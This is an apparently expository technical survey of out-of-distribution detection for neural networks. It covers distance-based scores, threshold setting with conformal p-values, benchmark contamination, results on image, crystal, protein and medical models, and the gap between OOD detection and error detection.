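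Wang and Xiao argue that for small changes, only pairs with nearly equal scores matter, since other pairs cannot change order. In a separate experiment with a slight repulsion from the class centre, they examined the 5% of pairs with the closest scores. The average relative change within these pairs had the same sign as the change in AUROC in 14 of 15 runs, while the average over all pairs had the wrong sign on all three datasets to which they transferred the setting. The average change in AUROC was at most about 0.002 for any dataset and network, and the analysis requires examples of OOD data, so it supports the explanation more than it offers a practical tool.

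In their comparison of static scores on ImageNet-1K, a similarity score with a separate length scale for each class had an AUROC of 0.732. Using one length scale for all classes raised it to 0.871, and replacing the individual examples with class centres of length 1 raised it to 0.902. Switching from Euclidean to cosine distance then changed nothing, as expected from the formula for unit vectors. Adapting a detector to each class can evidently make it worse, at least when each class's scale is estimated from few examples, as it was here (five anchors chosen from 12 images).

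### Checks on in-distribution data

Some problems with the geometry can be found without OOD examples. The following checks show whether a distance formula suits the ID data, but not whether OOD inputs will score higher. They need ID inputs that the network did not train on, because training can pull the training examples unusually close together.

1. **Compare the norms with those of a Gaussian.** Draw artificial embeddings from the fitted class Gaussians and compare the spread of their norms with that of the real embeddings, both within and between classes. If the real norms vary much more, scaling to length 1 is worth trying.
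2. **Plot the OOD score against the norm.** If the two are strongly correlated among ID inputs, the threshold will mostly separate long embeddings from short ones.
3. **Check the size of the Mahalanobis distances.** Measured to each example's own class centre, the average squared distance over the training examples always equals the number of features, whatever their distribution, so only held-out inputs are informative. With 512 features, 50,000 training examples and Gaussian classes, held-out inputs should average about 517 with a standard deviation of about 32. A much higher average means that the covariance matrix describes new inputs poorly, and a much higher standard deviation points to heavy tails or classes with different covariances.
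4. **Count false alarms by class.** A threshold that rejects 5% of ID inputs overall should reject roughly 5% of each class. If it rejects 30% of one class and none of many others, the classes differ too much in spread for a single covariance matrix or a single distance threshold.
5. **Change the coordinates.** Divide each feature by its standard deviation, recompute the distances and compare the rankings of the held-out inputs. An unscaled Mahalanobis distance should give the same ranking, apart from rounding and the effect of ε. If the ranking by Euclidean or cosine distance changes a great deal, it depends on a choice of units that the classifier's predictions leave open.

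## Setting the threshold and testing the detector

A score only ranks inputs, so the builder also has to choose a threshold above which the detector flags an input as out-of-distribution (OOD). In-distribution data are enough to set this threshold, but measuring how many OOD inputs the detector catches also requires OOD data. Choosing these data badly can make a detector look much better or worse than it is.

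### From score to decision

1. Hold out ID data that neither the network nor the detector has trained on.
2. Score these inputs and take a high quantile as the threshold. The 95th percentile flags about 5% of new ID inputs, and the 99th about 1%.
3. Choose between one threshold for all inputs and one per class.
4. Decide what happens to a flagged input. It might go to a person, to a slower model or back to the sensor for another reading.

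The training examples' scores are a poor substitute in the second step because they tend to be too low, especially in a neighbour-based detector, where every training example is its own neighbour at distance 0. A threshold set from them flags too many new ID inputs.

In *Distance Matters For Improving Performance Estimation Under Covariate Shift*, Roschewitz and Glocker (2023) score each input by its average distance to the 25 nearest training examples and set the threshold at the 99th percentile of scores on held-out in-distribution data. They also tried a separate threshold for each class, because a single threshold can be too lenient for classes whose examples lie close together and too strict for classes that are more spread out.

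Per-class thresholds need enough held-out examples in every class. Roschewitz and Glocker use the common threshold for any class with fewer than 20, but even 20 are too few to estimate a 99th percentile. They group the held-out examples by true label but choose a new input's threshold by its predicted label, because its true label is unknown. Grouping the held-out examples by predicted label too would keep the false-alarm rate closer to its target when the classifier makes many errors.

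### Conformal p-values

A quantile from a small sample is uncertain. The *conformal p-value* takes the sample size into account. With n held-out scores s₁ to sₙ and a new score s, it is

p = (1 + number of sᵢ ≥ s) / (n + 1).

*ConfHit* (2026) gives the same formula with ≤ instead of ≥, because its scores are ordered in the opposite direction. If we flag every input with p ≤ 0.05, the probability of flagging an ID input is at most 5%. This requires only that the held-out inputs and the new one are *exchangeable*, meaning that every order of them is equally likely, as with independent draws from one distribution. The new score is then equally likely to take any rank among the n + 1 scores, so it lands in the top 5% at most 5% of the time.

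In the small example, suppose we hold out 999 members of class 1 and use the Mahalanobis distance to its centre. About 457 of them should lie farther out than P, which gives p = 458/1000 ≈ 0.46. Probably none lies farther out than Q, which would make its p-value 1/1000. With Euclidean distance, Q's p-value would be about 0.3. The false-alarm guarantee holds for both detectors, but only the Mahalanobis detector flags Q. The guarantee holds for any score, even a random number, and doesn't cover how many OOD inputs the detector will catch.

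With n held-out examples, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1). For a class with 20 held-out examples, that is 4.8%, which is low enough for a 5% false-alarm rate but not for a 1% rate. A 1% rate requires at least 99 examples.

The 5% is also an average over all possible held-out samples. For continuous scores, a detector's actual false-alarm rate varies around 5% with a standard deviation of 0.7 percentage points with 999 held-out inputs and 2.2 points with 99. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, developed p-values that remain valid for the particular held-out sample used. Their results also give an upper bound on the share of ID inputs that a detector flags, and this bound holds for all thresholds simultaneously.

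The guarantee no longer holds if the data drift. If a hospital buys a new scanner, its images are no longer exchangeable with the held-out ones, and the detector may flag far more than 5% of them even if the classifier handles them well. *ConfHit* mentions extensions to covariate shift. These give more weight to held-out inputs that resemble the new data, so they require an estimate of how the distribution has changed. A builder who doesn't use them has to collect new held-out data after the change.

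Video and other sequences are a problem even without drift, because neighbouring frames are alike and false alarms come in runs. Boursinos and Koutsoukos (2021), in *Assurance Monitoring of Learning Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems Using Inductive Conformal Prediction*, note that conformal methods do worse on sequential inputs. They had earlier proposed querying the sensors again until the method reaches one confident decision.

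Their monitor's p-values can also guide what happens after it flags an input. It computes a p-value for every possible label and keeps the labels whose p-values are above a chosen level, say 5%.

- If one label remains, the system uses it.
- If several remain, the monitor raises an alarm and a person decides between them.
- If none remains, no known label is plausible, and the input may be OOD.

P-values of 0.40, 0.02 and 0.01 for three traffic signs would leave one label, and values of 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01 would leave none. Lowering the significance level reduces errors but leaves several labels more often. How well an empty set of labels identifies OOD inputs depends on the score. One of the scores that Boursinos and Koutsoukos use depends only on the labels of the nearest neighbours, so it can leave a single confident label for an input far from all the training data, as Papernot and McDaniel's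 credibility can.

### A threshold at the closest known error

The quantile rule fixes the share of ID inputs that the detector rejects. Sikar, Garcez and colleagues (2024), in *When to Accept Automated Predictions and When to Defer to Human Judgment?*, instead tried to exclude all wrong predictions. They averaged the softmax outputs of each class's correctly classified training examples to get a centre, then set the class's threshold at the smallest distance from any known wrong prediction to that centre. A person handles everything at or beyond the threshold, and they expected predictions below it to be 100% accurate. On MNIST, 4 of 9,838 correctly classified test digits (0.04%) lay beyond the thresholds, as did 4 of 9,873 for a vision transformer on CIFAR-10.

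These numbers are too good, apparently because of how the distances were measured. The thresholds for the ten digits all lie between 0.69 and 0.72, and the distances for wrong predictions range from there up to 1.40, as would be expected if they were measured to the centre of the *true* class. A wrong prediction gives the true class a probability of at most one half, which puts it at least √(0.5² + 0.5²) ≈ 0.71 from an output that is certain of that class. The threshold is therefore about 0.7 whatever the network has learned. The true class of a new input is unknown, so the detector has to measure the distance to the centre of the predicted class, and a confidently wrong prediction lies very close to that centre.

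The follow-up paper, *Explorations of the Softmax Space* (Sikar, d'Avila Garcez and Weyde, 2025), measures distance to the predicted class and confirms the problem. Within 0.05 of the centres, correct MNIST training predictions outnumbered wrong ones by 632 to 1. That is about 87 errors, all of which any threshold of 0.05 or more would accept. The paper also tests the digit classifier on other images converted to MNIST's format. The table gives the share accepted at several thresholds.

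| Limit on distance | MNIST digits | Digits from another collection | Letters | CIFAR-10 photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 99.9% | 99.3% | 97.4% | 85.5% |
| 0.2 | 96.1% | 81.6% | 58.0% | 16.5% |
| 0.1 | 93.9% | 72.4% | 47.0% | 6.9% |
| 0.05 | 91.8% | 67.8% | 38.7% | 3.0% |

At 0.7, roughly where the closest-error rule puts the threshold, the detector accepts nearly all letters and most photographs. The 95% quantile lies between 0.1 and 0.2, where it rejects most photographs and about half the letters. The same limit rejects between 18% and 28% of real digits from the other collection, though a user who relied on the quantile would expect about 5%. (The MNIST column uses training images, which may account for part of the gap.)

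The closest-error rule would still be fragile if it measured distance to the predicted class, because the threshold depends on a single example. One wrong label near a centre can push the threshold almost to zero, and a class with no known errors has no threshold. If the next error is exchangeable with m known ones, it falls inside the threshold with probability 1/(m + 1), which is 3% for the digit 0, which had 33 errors in training. The rule therefore limits missed errors just as a conformal p-value limits false alarms, but it does not limit how many correct predictions it discards.

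### How many flags are right

Whether a flag is worth acting on depends on how common OOD inputs are. Suppose 1% of 10,000 inputs are OOD, the threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs, and FPR95 is 35.3%, the average that Janiak and colleagues reached on ImageNet with their adjusted embeddings.

| | Flagged | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| OOD inputs | 65 | 35 | 100 |
| ID inputs | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |

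Of the 560 flagged inputs, 65 are OOD, which is under 12%, so a reviewer checks nearly nine inputs for every OOD input found. Checking inputs at random would take a hundred. The detector also lowers the share of OOD inputs among those accepted from 1% to 0.4%.

A better score would not help much at this threshold, because even a detector that caught all 100 OOD inputs would raise 495 false alarms, and only 17% of its flags would be correct. The quantile sets the false alarm rate, so a stricter quantile reduces false alarms. At the 99th percentile there are 99 false alarms, and if the detector still catches 40 OOD inputs, 29% of its flags are correct. If 10% of the inputs were OOD, 59% of the flags would be correct at the original threshold.

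One can control the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of flags that are wrong, instead of fixing the share of ID inputs flagged. The standard procedure, from Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg, sorts the p-values of all N inputs, finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most kq/N, where q is the tolerated rate, and flags the k inputs with the smallest p-values. Conformal p-values computed from the same held-out data depend on one another, which could have invalidated the procedure, but Bates and colleagues proved that it still controls the false discovery rate.

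The procedure needs a lot of held-out data when OOD inputs are rare. For example, if q = 10% and 100 of the N = 10,000 test inputs are OOD, then with 999 held-out inputs the smallest possible p-value is 0.001, and the procedure flags nothing unless at least 100 test inputs have that p-value. About 10 ID inputs will have it by chance, so about 90 of the 100 OOD inputs would need to have it too. With 99,999 held-out inputs, a single extreme input could be enough.

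### What belongs in a test set

None of this measures how many OOD inputs a detector will catch, which depends on the inputs. How well a detector catches house numbers is little guide to how well it will catch an unknown breed of dog, so a test needs both near and far OOD sets, with a separate figure for each. OpenOOD, the most widely used collection for images, standardises such comparisons. According to *MOOD*, it covers more than 30 methods, and its datasets for ImageNet include Textures, iNaturalist, SSB-hard and NINCO.

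Simple synthetic images, such as a plain black square, serve as unit tests. A detector that fails them has an obvious fault, though it may still be poor if it passes. Bitterwolf and colleagues found that many combinations of classifier and detector fail these tests, and concluded that most detection methods do not work reliably with an arbitrary classifier.

Bitterwolf and colleagues built NINCO because many existing OOD sets contained known classes. Suppose 200 of 1,000 supposedly OOD images show a known object, and a detector accepts 95% of ID images and 20% of truly OOD ones. It accepts 190 of the 200 mislabeled images and 160 of the other 800, so its measured error is 35% instead of 20%. Even a detector that rejected every truly OOD image would appear to miss 19% if it still accepted 95% of ID images. Detectors that reject familiar objects also score better on contaminated sets. After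 removing the contamination, Bitterwolf and colleagues found that many detectors worked better than previously thought. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes NINCO as 5,879 hand-checked images in 64 classes and lists a larger curated set, ImageNet-OOD, with 31,807 images in 637 classes.

The ID data can be contaminated too. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 2,597 of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images that an earlier relabelling project had left without a class. Two annotators checked each image using a language model's description, a reverse image search and the most similar ImageNet classes, and a third helped settle disagreements. They found 655 images that showed something outside the 1,000 classes, such as a Denison barb (a small fish) labelled *electric ray*. Another 962 showed a known class,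 and 980 remained unclear. Of the 474 images that the earlier annotators had explicitly placed outside ImageNet, 42% contained a known object.

The 655 images are a hard test. Among 21 detectors on eight classifiers, the best combination had an FPR95 of 64.4%, whereas Müller and Hein report 18.4% on NINCO with their best model. The images are hard partly because every one had already misled ImageNet's original labellers. They also come from the same source as the ID data. Other benchmarks take their OOD images from elsewhere, so a detector may partly be recognising a different style of photograph.

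Leaving such images in the ID set also distorts its statistics. If a detector flags 36% of the 655, about 230 of the 2,500 "false alarms" at a 95% threshold are correctly flagged.

For object detectors, which draw boxes around the things they find in a picture, a test can also miss failures. *FindMeIfYouCan* (Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues, 2025) examined the standard benchmark and found known classes in its OOD images, including unlabelled people and dining tables. In one combination of training and test data, the network drew no box in 59% of the OOD images. Only boxes receive an OOD score, so AUROC and FPR95 covered only the other 41% and left out every unknown object that the network had overlooked. After cleaning the data and sorting it by similarity, the paper found that networks located near OOD objects more easily than far ones, but also mistook the near ones for known classes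 more often.

The other common way to get flattering figures is to tune the detector on the same kind of OOD input it will be tested on. In one test, Lee and colleagues' detector wrongly accepted seven times as many house numbers when it had not been tuned on them. Choosing the best of several detectors after seeing the results also inflates the figures. Rozumnyi and colleagues report the best of 21 detectors for each classifier, so a user who had to choose one in advance would probably do worse than 64.4%. If tuning requires OOD examples, they should differ in kind from those in the test.

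Small differences between detectors should be judged against the size of the test set. With 655 images, an FPR95 of 64% has a standard error of 1.9 percentage points. The best combination led the next-best detector on the same network by 2.8 points, not much more than that standard error.

### When every detector is near chance

Nearly all this testing has used image classifiers. *MOOD* tests 15 detectors on networks that predict properties of crystals, such as refractive index or stiffness, from their atomic structure. The benchmark has 264 settings, which combine five prediction tasks, four network designs and 15 ways of leaving out a group of materials, such as all oxides or all cubic crystals. Every detector had a median AUROC within 0.01 of chance. Cosine distance to the nearest training example had the highest average AUROC, 0.531.

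To test whether the embeddings contained any usable signal, the researchers trained simple classifiers, called *probes*, to separate ID from OOD embeddings. Probes need OOD labels, so they are useful for diagnosing a failure but cannot replace a detector.

| Predicted property | Linear probe | Cosine distance |
|---|---|---|
| Refractive index | 0.599 | 0.569 |
| Shear modulus | 0.600 | 0.560 |
| Bulk modulus | 0.494 | 0.505 |
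| Formation energy | 0.500 | 0.502 |
| Phonon frequency | 0.499 | 0.506 |

For the last three properties, the probes found no difference between the ID and OOD materials, even where their chemical composition differed substantially. The network had evidently discarded the difference, as in feature collapse, so no distance in that embedding could have recovered it. Measuring distance on the composition might work, but the benchmark did not try it.

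For the first two properties, the researchers conclude that a signal exists but the detectors fail to extract it. On average, the probes scored only 0.03 to 0.04 higher than cosine distance, even though they were trained with OOD labels. Individual settings provide stronger evidence for the conclusion, since some probes separated the groups almost perfectly.

The choice of shifts explains part of the result. In 111 of the 264 settings, the network's error was no higher on the OOD group than on the ID group, so a user would have had little reason to want the OOD inputs flagged. In the other 153, detection improved as the error grew, with the AUROC of cosine distance rising by about 0.18 for each doubling of the error.

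Results on another kind of molecular model were better. Graber, Armegioiu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Molecular Complexes via Diffusion Models for Irregular Graphs*, left entire protein families out of the training data of GEMS, a network that predicts how strongly a molecule binds to a protein. Standard detectors on its embeddings, including Mahalanobis and neighbour distance, scored between 0.66 and 0.93 on the seven excluded families and 0.55 on a milder shift. Each figure is for whichever of five detectors scored best on that test set, so the figures are somewhat optimistic. This selection alone cannot explain the gap to *MOOD*, because even the best detector of each type in each setting averaged no more than 0.553 there. For these networks, an unseen protein family is probably a larger change than an unseen crystal shape.

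### Neighbours or Mahalanobis?

Studies comparing the two main distances seem to contradict each other. In 2022, Sun and colleagues found neighbour distance clearly better on CIFAR, but the Mahalanobis distance did better in the large ImageNet comparisons of 2025 and 2026. The studies differ in several respects.

| Study | Networks | Embeddings scaled to length 1 | Better distance |
|---|---|---|---|
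| Sun and colleagues | ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 | for neighbours only | neighbours |
| Roschewitz and Glocker | many designs, 13 tasks | for neither | neighbours |
| Ghosal and colleagues | DenseNet trained on CIFAR | for both | neighbours |
| Müller and Hein | 44 ImageNet models, many pretrained on more data | for both | Mahalanobis |
| Rozumnyi and colleagues | eight ImageNet models, most pretrained on more data | tested with and without for Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis or its relative version, on six of eight |
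| *MOOD* | networks for crystals | for neighbours | neither (0.512 and 0.513) |

Scaling explains part of the conflict. In many networks, the Mahalanobis distance works less well on unscaled embeddings, which the first two studies used. The Mahalanobis distance had six wins in Rozumnyi and colleagues' tests, all from scaled versions. But Ghosal and colleagues scaled the embeddings for both methods, and the nearest-neighbour method still did better.

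The results also depend on which OOD data are used for testing. In Sun and colleagues' tests with standard training, neighbour distance came out ahead because of its results on two sets of scene photographs. The ImageNet studies include much more near-OOD data.

That leaves the network as the most likely main cause. A small network trained only on CIFAR may give its classes irregular shapes that distances to neighbours can capture but a single covariance matrix can't. Large pretrained models seem to produce embeddings that fit one covariance matrix fairly well once they are scaled to length 1, and ImageNet provides over a million training examples for estimating that matrix. This explanation remains an inference, because although Müller and Hein, and Rozumnyi and colleagues, compared many networks on the same OOD data, those networks differ in design, size and pretraining simultaneously.

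The scaled Mahalanobis distance is the better first choice for a large pretrained image model, and neighbour distance is the better first choice for a small network trained from scratch. The Mahalanobis distance also needs far less storage. Computing both on the same embeddings takes little extra work, and testing them on the expected kind of shift is more informative than either method's average result.

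### Estimating accuracy from distance

Distance can also help estimate a classifier's accuracy on a new batch of unlabelled inputs. A common method, *average thresholded confidence*, uses only the softmax output. It sets a confidence limit so that the share of held-out ID inputs below it equals the classifier's error rate on those inputs. The estimated accuracy on the new batch is then the share of predictions above the limit. For example, if the classifier is 90% accurate on the held-out inputs, 10% of them fall below the limit. If 25% of the new batch falls below it, the estimated accuracy is 75%.

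Estimating accuracy as the share of predictions that are confident enough tends to give too high a figure, because networks can be confident about inputs far from their training data. Roschewitz and Glocker therefore count a prediction as correct only if its input also passes their distance threshold. If 750 predictions in a batch of 1,000 are confident enough but 120 of those inputs are too far away, the estimate falls from 75% to 63%.

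They tested this on 13 classification tasks, with 18 to 259 networks for each. The table gives the estimate's average error, in percentage points of accuracy, for some of the shifts.

| Shift | Confidence only | With distance, one threshold per class |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs to sketches | 6.1 | 3.3 |
| Handwritten digits to house numbers | 49.5 | 16.0 |
| Photographs to paintings, cartoons and sketches | 46.0 | 26.2 |
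| Tissue slides with different staining | 6.9 | 4.7 |
| Wildlife cameras at new locations | 7.2 | 9.1 |

Across all tasks, the distance check reduced the error by a median of 30%. The wildlife data were the exception because many of their 182 animal classes had few or no held-out examples. This led to poor distance thresholds, and the per-class version did worse than a single threshold.

The check assumes that every distant input is misclassified, so it can only lower the estimate. When the shift is large, it may lower the estimate too far, and an estimate that is wrong by 26 points is useful mainly as a warning. COT, a method that compares the softmax outputs with the class proportions in the ID data, was off by only 12.6 points on the paintings, cartoons and sketches. Roschewitz and Glocker argue that when data are very unfamiliar, it is better to audit a model unnecessarily than to be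 falsely reassured about it.

Later work has linked unfamiliarity to error in models that predict a quantity. Graber and colleagues trained a separate generative model on the same protein data as GEMS and used it to estimate how probable each new complex was. Across eight datasets, the median log-likelihood had a correlation of −0.88 with the average error of GEMS. They left out a ninth dataset, of small, simple molecules from an excluded protein family, because the generative model rated these as more typical than its own training data. The relation was weaker for individual complexes, although large errors were concentrated among the improbable ones.

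*MOOD* measured the benefit for single predictions by withholding those that a detector rated most anomalous. On a scale where 0 means withholding at random and 1 means withholding the worst predictions first, the detectors averaged between 0.14 and 0.37. The link between AUROC and error in that benchmark can't be used in advance either, because measuring the error requires the true values for the OOD materials.

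## When distance and reliability come apart

A distance score can mislead a user who treats it as a measure of reliability, because a model can be wrong about inputs near its training data and right about inputs far from it. There are four cases, depending on whether the input is near or far and whether the model is right or wrong.

| Case | Example | Detector's decision | Effect in use |
|---|---|---|---|
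| Near and right | an ordinary photograph of a cat, labelled *cat* | usually accepts | correct answers, plus the false alarms that the threshold allows |
| Near and wrong | a dog, labelled *cat* by a network that never saw dogs | accepts | an error without a warning |
| Far and right | a very bright photograph of a cat, still labelled *cat* | flags | somebody checks an answer that was fine |
| Far and wrong | a slice from a chest CT scan, given to a classifier of chest X-rays | flags | a meaningless answer goes no further |

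In the small example, a Mahalanobis detector accepts P and flags Q. If both points come from the known classes, the prediction for P is riskier than the prediction for Q.

In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) brightened CIFAR-10 test images in steps. A ResNet classified 93.7% of the original images correctly, 80.4% at a brightness factor of 2, 55.2% at 3 and 37.9% at 4. It still recognised one cat at the highest brightness, but it misclassified an unaltered image of a frog. They point out that there is no obvious brightness at which an image becomes out-of-distribution.

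A network can misclassify inputs whose features are close to those of the training data for two reasons. The frog is an in-distribution image that is hard for the network to classify, so even a perfect OOD detector would accept it. The dog is out-of-distribution, but the network computes features for it that resemble a cat's, so the detector fails to flag it.

*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) describes a similar danger for aircraft. A camera image can look valid and produce a confident output even when the internal features the output should depend on are absent. The paper proposes checking for those features directly.

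### Familiar features from an unfamiliar input

Li and colleagues argue that feature distance measures whether an input's features are unusual, while the user wants to know whether the input comes from a different distribution. Distance can reveal a different distribution only if the network has learned features in which OOD inputs differ from the training data, and training on the known classes alone does not ensure that.

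One experiment used a ResNet-18 trained on three CIFAR-10 classes (airplanes, cats and trucks), which classified 95% of the images from these classes correctly. With dogs as the OOD data, the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing, and a plot of the embeddings showed the dogs almost entirely on top of the cats. This feature collapse is easy to explain, because a network can tell cats from airplanes and trucks by features that dogs share. The experiment proves that the failure can happen, but it doesn't show how common it is, because it used very few classes and an unknown class that closely resembles one of them.

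To study larger networks, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier, which they called an *oracle*, on labeled features of both ID and OOD images and measured its AUROC on held-out images. The oracle has a large advantage over an ordinary detector, which is trained without OOD examples. Even so, it could not cleanly separate ImageNet from the harder OOD datasets in any of four networks, two ResNets and two ViTs.

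They call the oracle's remaining error irreducible for every method that uses the same features. That claim is too strong, because the oracle is a linear classifier and can only divide the space with a flat boundary. Suppose all the ID inputs belong to class 1 of the small example, and the OOD inputs lie half at (0, 2) and half at (0, −2). Every linear score has an AUROC of 0.5, because the two groups of OOD inputs lie on opposite sides of the cloud. The squared Mahalanobis distance of every OOD input is 16. Only about one ID input in 3,000 is farther away, so the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance is almost 1. A better oracle might find a signal that the linear one missed. On ImageNet-OOD, though, the linear oracle consistently beat the best of six standard detectors, so the features contained information that those detectors did not use.

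### The useful directions depend on the OOD data

Li and colleagues used principal component analysis, which finds the directions of largest variance, to measure how much irrelevant directions worsen detection by Mahalanobis distance. They applied it to the ID and OOD features together, kept the first 32, 64, 128 or 256 components, and chose the number that gave the highest AUROC. This raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average and, for the ViTs, closed nearly all of the gap to the linear oracle.

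A user couldn't repeat this procedure, because it requires the OOD data at both steps. Li and colleagues also found that the choice of components does not transfer between OOD datasets. In one ViT, the 32 components that helped detect ImageNet-OOD made detection worse for Textures and iNaturalist. So the embedding can hold a useful signal even when the ID data don't reliably indicate where to find it. This fits the earlier disagreement, in which Kamoi and Kobayashi found the signal in different directions from Ren and colleagues, who used different OOD data.

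For the same reason, a more accurate description of the training data does not always give a better detector. Li and colleagues use a one-dimensional example in which ID inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0, OOD inputs follow one with mean 2, and both have variance 1. If the score is the distance from the true ID mean, the AUROC is 0.855. If the score is the distance from a point far below 0, larger inputs always score higher, and the AUROC rises to 0.921. That point is a very poor estimate of the ID mean, but it works better here because the OOD inputs tend to be larger than the ID inputs. If the OOD mean were −2, the same detector's AUROC would be 0.079.

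A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet showed a similar effect. Replacing the estimated covariance matrix step by step with the identity matrix, which ignores the shape of the data, steadily worsened the Gaussian model's fit to the in-distribution features but raised its AUROC on ImageNet-OOD at every step.

*Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) reports a comparable gap between supervised and unsupervised detection. Balachandran switched off parts of a network's attention mechanism in 25 different ways and recorded how each input's embedding changed. A linear classifier trained with OOD labels then separated ID from OOD inputs with AUROCs from 0.87 to 1.00 across 19 settings. Detectors fitted only to ID data did worse. For four types of document left out of training, the Mahalanobis distance on the same measurements scored between 0.82 and 0.91, compared with 0.96 to 0.99 for the linear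 classifier. The gap was much larger for a newsgroup about Mac hardware, where the linear classifier scored 0.88 and no unsupervised detector exceeded 0.60.

In the same study, an initial failure turned out to be a fault in the test. Memos served as the OOD class, and the detector's AUROC was 0.326, far below chance. But the network had been trained on memos, and the examples used to fit the detector also included them, so it was correct for the detector to score them as familiar. After Balachandran removed the memos and retrained the network, the detector's AUROC rose to 0.911, and the ordinary Mahalanobis distance on the embeddings improved from 0.555 to 0.937. A check of 24 standard dataset pairs flagged only CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, which Balachandran attributes to the difficulty of that pair. This kind of leak therefore does not explain near-OOD failures in general, but an AUROC far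 below 0.5 is a good reason to look for one.

### Larger models, combined scores and other replies

Larger models and more training data help, but Li and colleagues found that progress on near OOD was slow. On ImageNet-OOD, even with DINOv2's largest model, ViT-G/14, the linear oracle's AUROC was more than 5 percentage points below perfect, and the best standard detector's was lower still. Using softmax confidence on the same images gave an FPR95 of 77.4% with a ResNet-50 and 56.2% with the much larger ViT-G/14, which means that more than half of the OOD images were still accepted as in-distribution.

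Combining feature distance with class scores did not solve the problem either. Li and colleagues added the normalised Mahalanobis distance to softmax confidence, and tested ViM. Both combinations helped with Textures in many networks, but neither was consistently better than simpler methods on iNaturalist or ImageNet-OOD. The class scores are computed from the same features, so if images of a dog and a cat have identical features, they also have identical class scores.

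Results from networks with broad pretraining are the most persuasive reply to the main argument, and they weaken it to some extent. Fort (2022), in *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection*, reports an AUROC of 0.980 for the Mahalanobis distance on CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, using a large ViT that was broadly pretrained and then fine-tuned on CIFAR-100. The human benchmark is about 0.96. However, deliberately altered inputs can defeat even a detector this strong. Barkley and colleagues' near-OOD results with DINOv3 also support the case for broad pretraining.

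Li and colleagues accept that pretraining on many classes generally helps. But in their comparison of 54 models, detection jumped among networks pretrained on ImageNet-21K, while classification accuracy hardly changed. The ImageNet-OOD images come from ImageNet-21K, so these networks had already seen the classes that were supposed to be unknown. The same may be true of Fort's network, since a collection with thousands of everyday classes very probably includes airplanes and frogs. Prior exposure helps users if the pretraining covers what the system will meet, but it gives less reassurance about a rare disease or a newly designed machine part.

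Another approach is to train the network with OOD examples and an extra class for "anything else". Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. The network put bottles and cans in that class, but not hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than like cups. The method works if the builder can collect examples that resemble future OOD inputs, but collecting them is often impossible.

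### Wrong organ, new disease, different scanner

The kind of shift matters a great deal in medical imaging. *Out-of-distribution Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (Hong, Yue and colleagues, 2024) adds a third category, *contextual shift*, to semantic and covariate shift. In a contextual shift, the image shows a different part of the body or comes from a different kind of scan than the training images.

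Suppose a classifier trained to distinguish two lung conditions on chest X-rays receives a CT slice from a patient with one of these conditions, and then an X-ray with poor contrast from another such patient. Both images show a disease the classifier was trained on and differ from the training data only in appearance, so the usual definitions would call both covariate shifts. But the classifier may well diagnose the poor X-ray correctly, while its answer for the CT slice is meaningless.

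| Shift | Example | Can the classifier be right? | Reported results for Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contextual | a CT slice given to an X-ray classifier | not in any meaningful way | good |
| Semantic | a disease missing from the training classes | no | poor |
| Covariate | a child's X-ray when the training data show adults | yes | good in some chest X-ray studies |

Mahalanobis distance works well for detecting the wrong kind of scan, which is usually far from the training data and misclassified. It works poorly for new diseases, the cases a radiologist would most want to know about, because their images are often close to the training data even though the classifier gets them wrong. It may also flag images with a covariate shift that the classifier can handle.

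The weakness on new diseases appeared in studies of chest X-rays, retinal scans and skin lesions. Hong and colleagues cite one explanation, that the classes in X-ray images are less separated in the embedding than those in everyday photographs. Some of this evidence comes from papers that used the Mahalanobis distance only as a baseline for their own new method, which may have made the distance look worse. In one broad comparison, the best method overall was a simple logistic classifier trained on features of both ID and OOD images. Training on OOD images gave it an advantage that, like the advantage of Li and colleagues' oracle, a detector for unspecified inputs lacks.

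The appropriate response to a rejected image also depends on the type of shift. Hong and colleagues regard images with a contextual shift as input errors to reject outright. A physician can label a scan that shows a new disease and add it to the data for later training. Images with a covariate shift can also be added to the training data, since a clinical model must work across different hospitals and patients.

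### Should the target be the model's errors?

Guérin and colleagues propose that a monitor should detect wrong predictions, whatever their cause. They define the *scope* of a model f as the set of inputs on which it is correct,

D_f = { x : f(x) = Ω(x) },

where Ω(x) is the true answer. Detecting inputs outside this set is *out-of-model-scope* detection. Unlike the set of OOD inputs, the scope changes when the model changes. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) adopts this idea for aircraft landing systems and describes OOD detection as at best a rough proxy for finding errors.

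Guérin and colleagues measured how rough the proxy is by simulating a perfect OOD detector, which flags every OOD input and no others. They tested it with two networks on 27 OOD datasets, nine each with new classes, covariate shifts and adversarial changes. With new classes, the perfect detector missed more than 7% of the classifier's errors in most tests. With the other two kinds of shift, it missed a larger share and also rejected many correct predictions.

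The 7% depends on how many of the test inputs are OOD. When few are, even a perfect OOD detector misses most of the classifier's errors. Suppose a classifier is right about 93.7% of ID inputs and wrong about every input from a new class. If the test has 10,000 inputs of each kind, the detector catches 10,000 of the 10,630 errors, or 94%. If only 100 of 10,000 inputs come from new classes, the classifier makes 624 errors on the other 9,900, so the detector catches 100 of 724, or 14%.

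The classifier correctly labels 55.2% of images brightened by a factor of 3. In a set with equal numbers of brightened and original images, a perfect OOD detector would flag all the brightened images and none of the originals. More than half of its flags would therefore fall on correct predictions, and it would miss the 12% of errors that occur on the original images.

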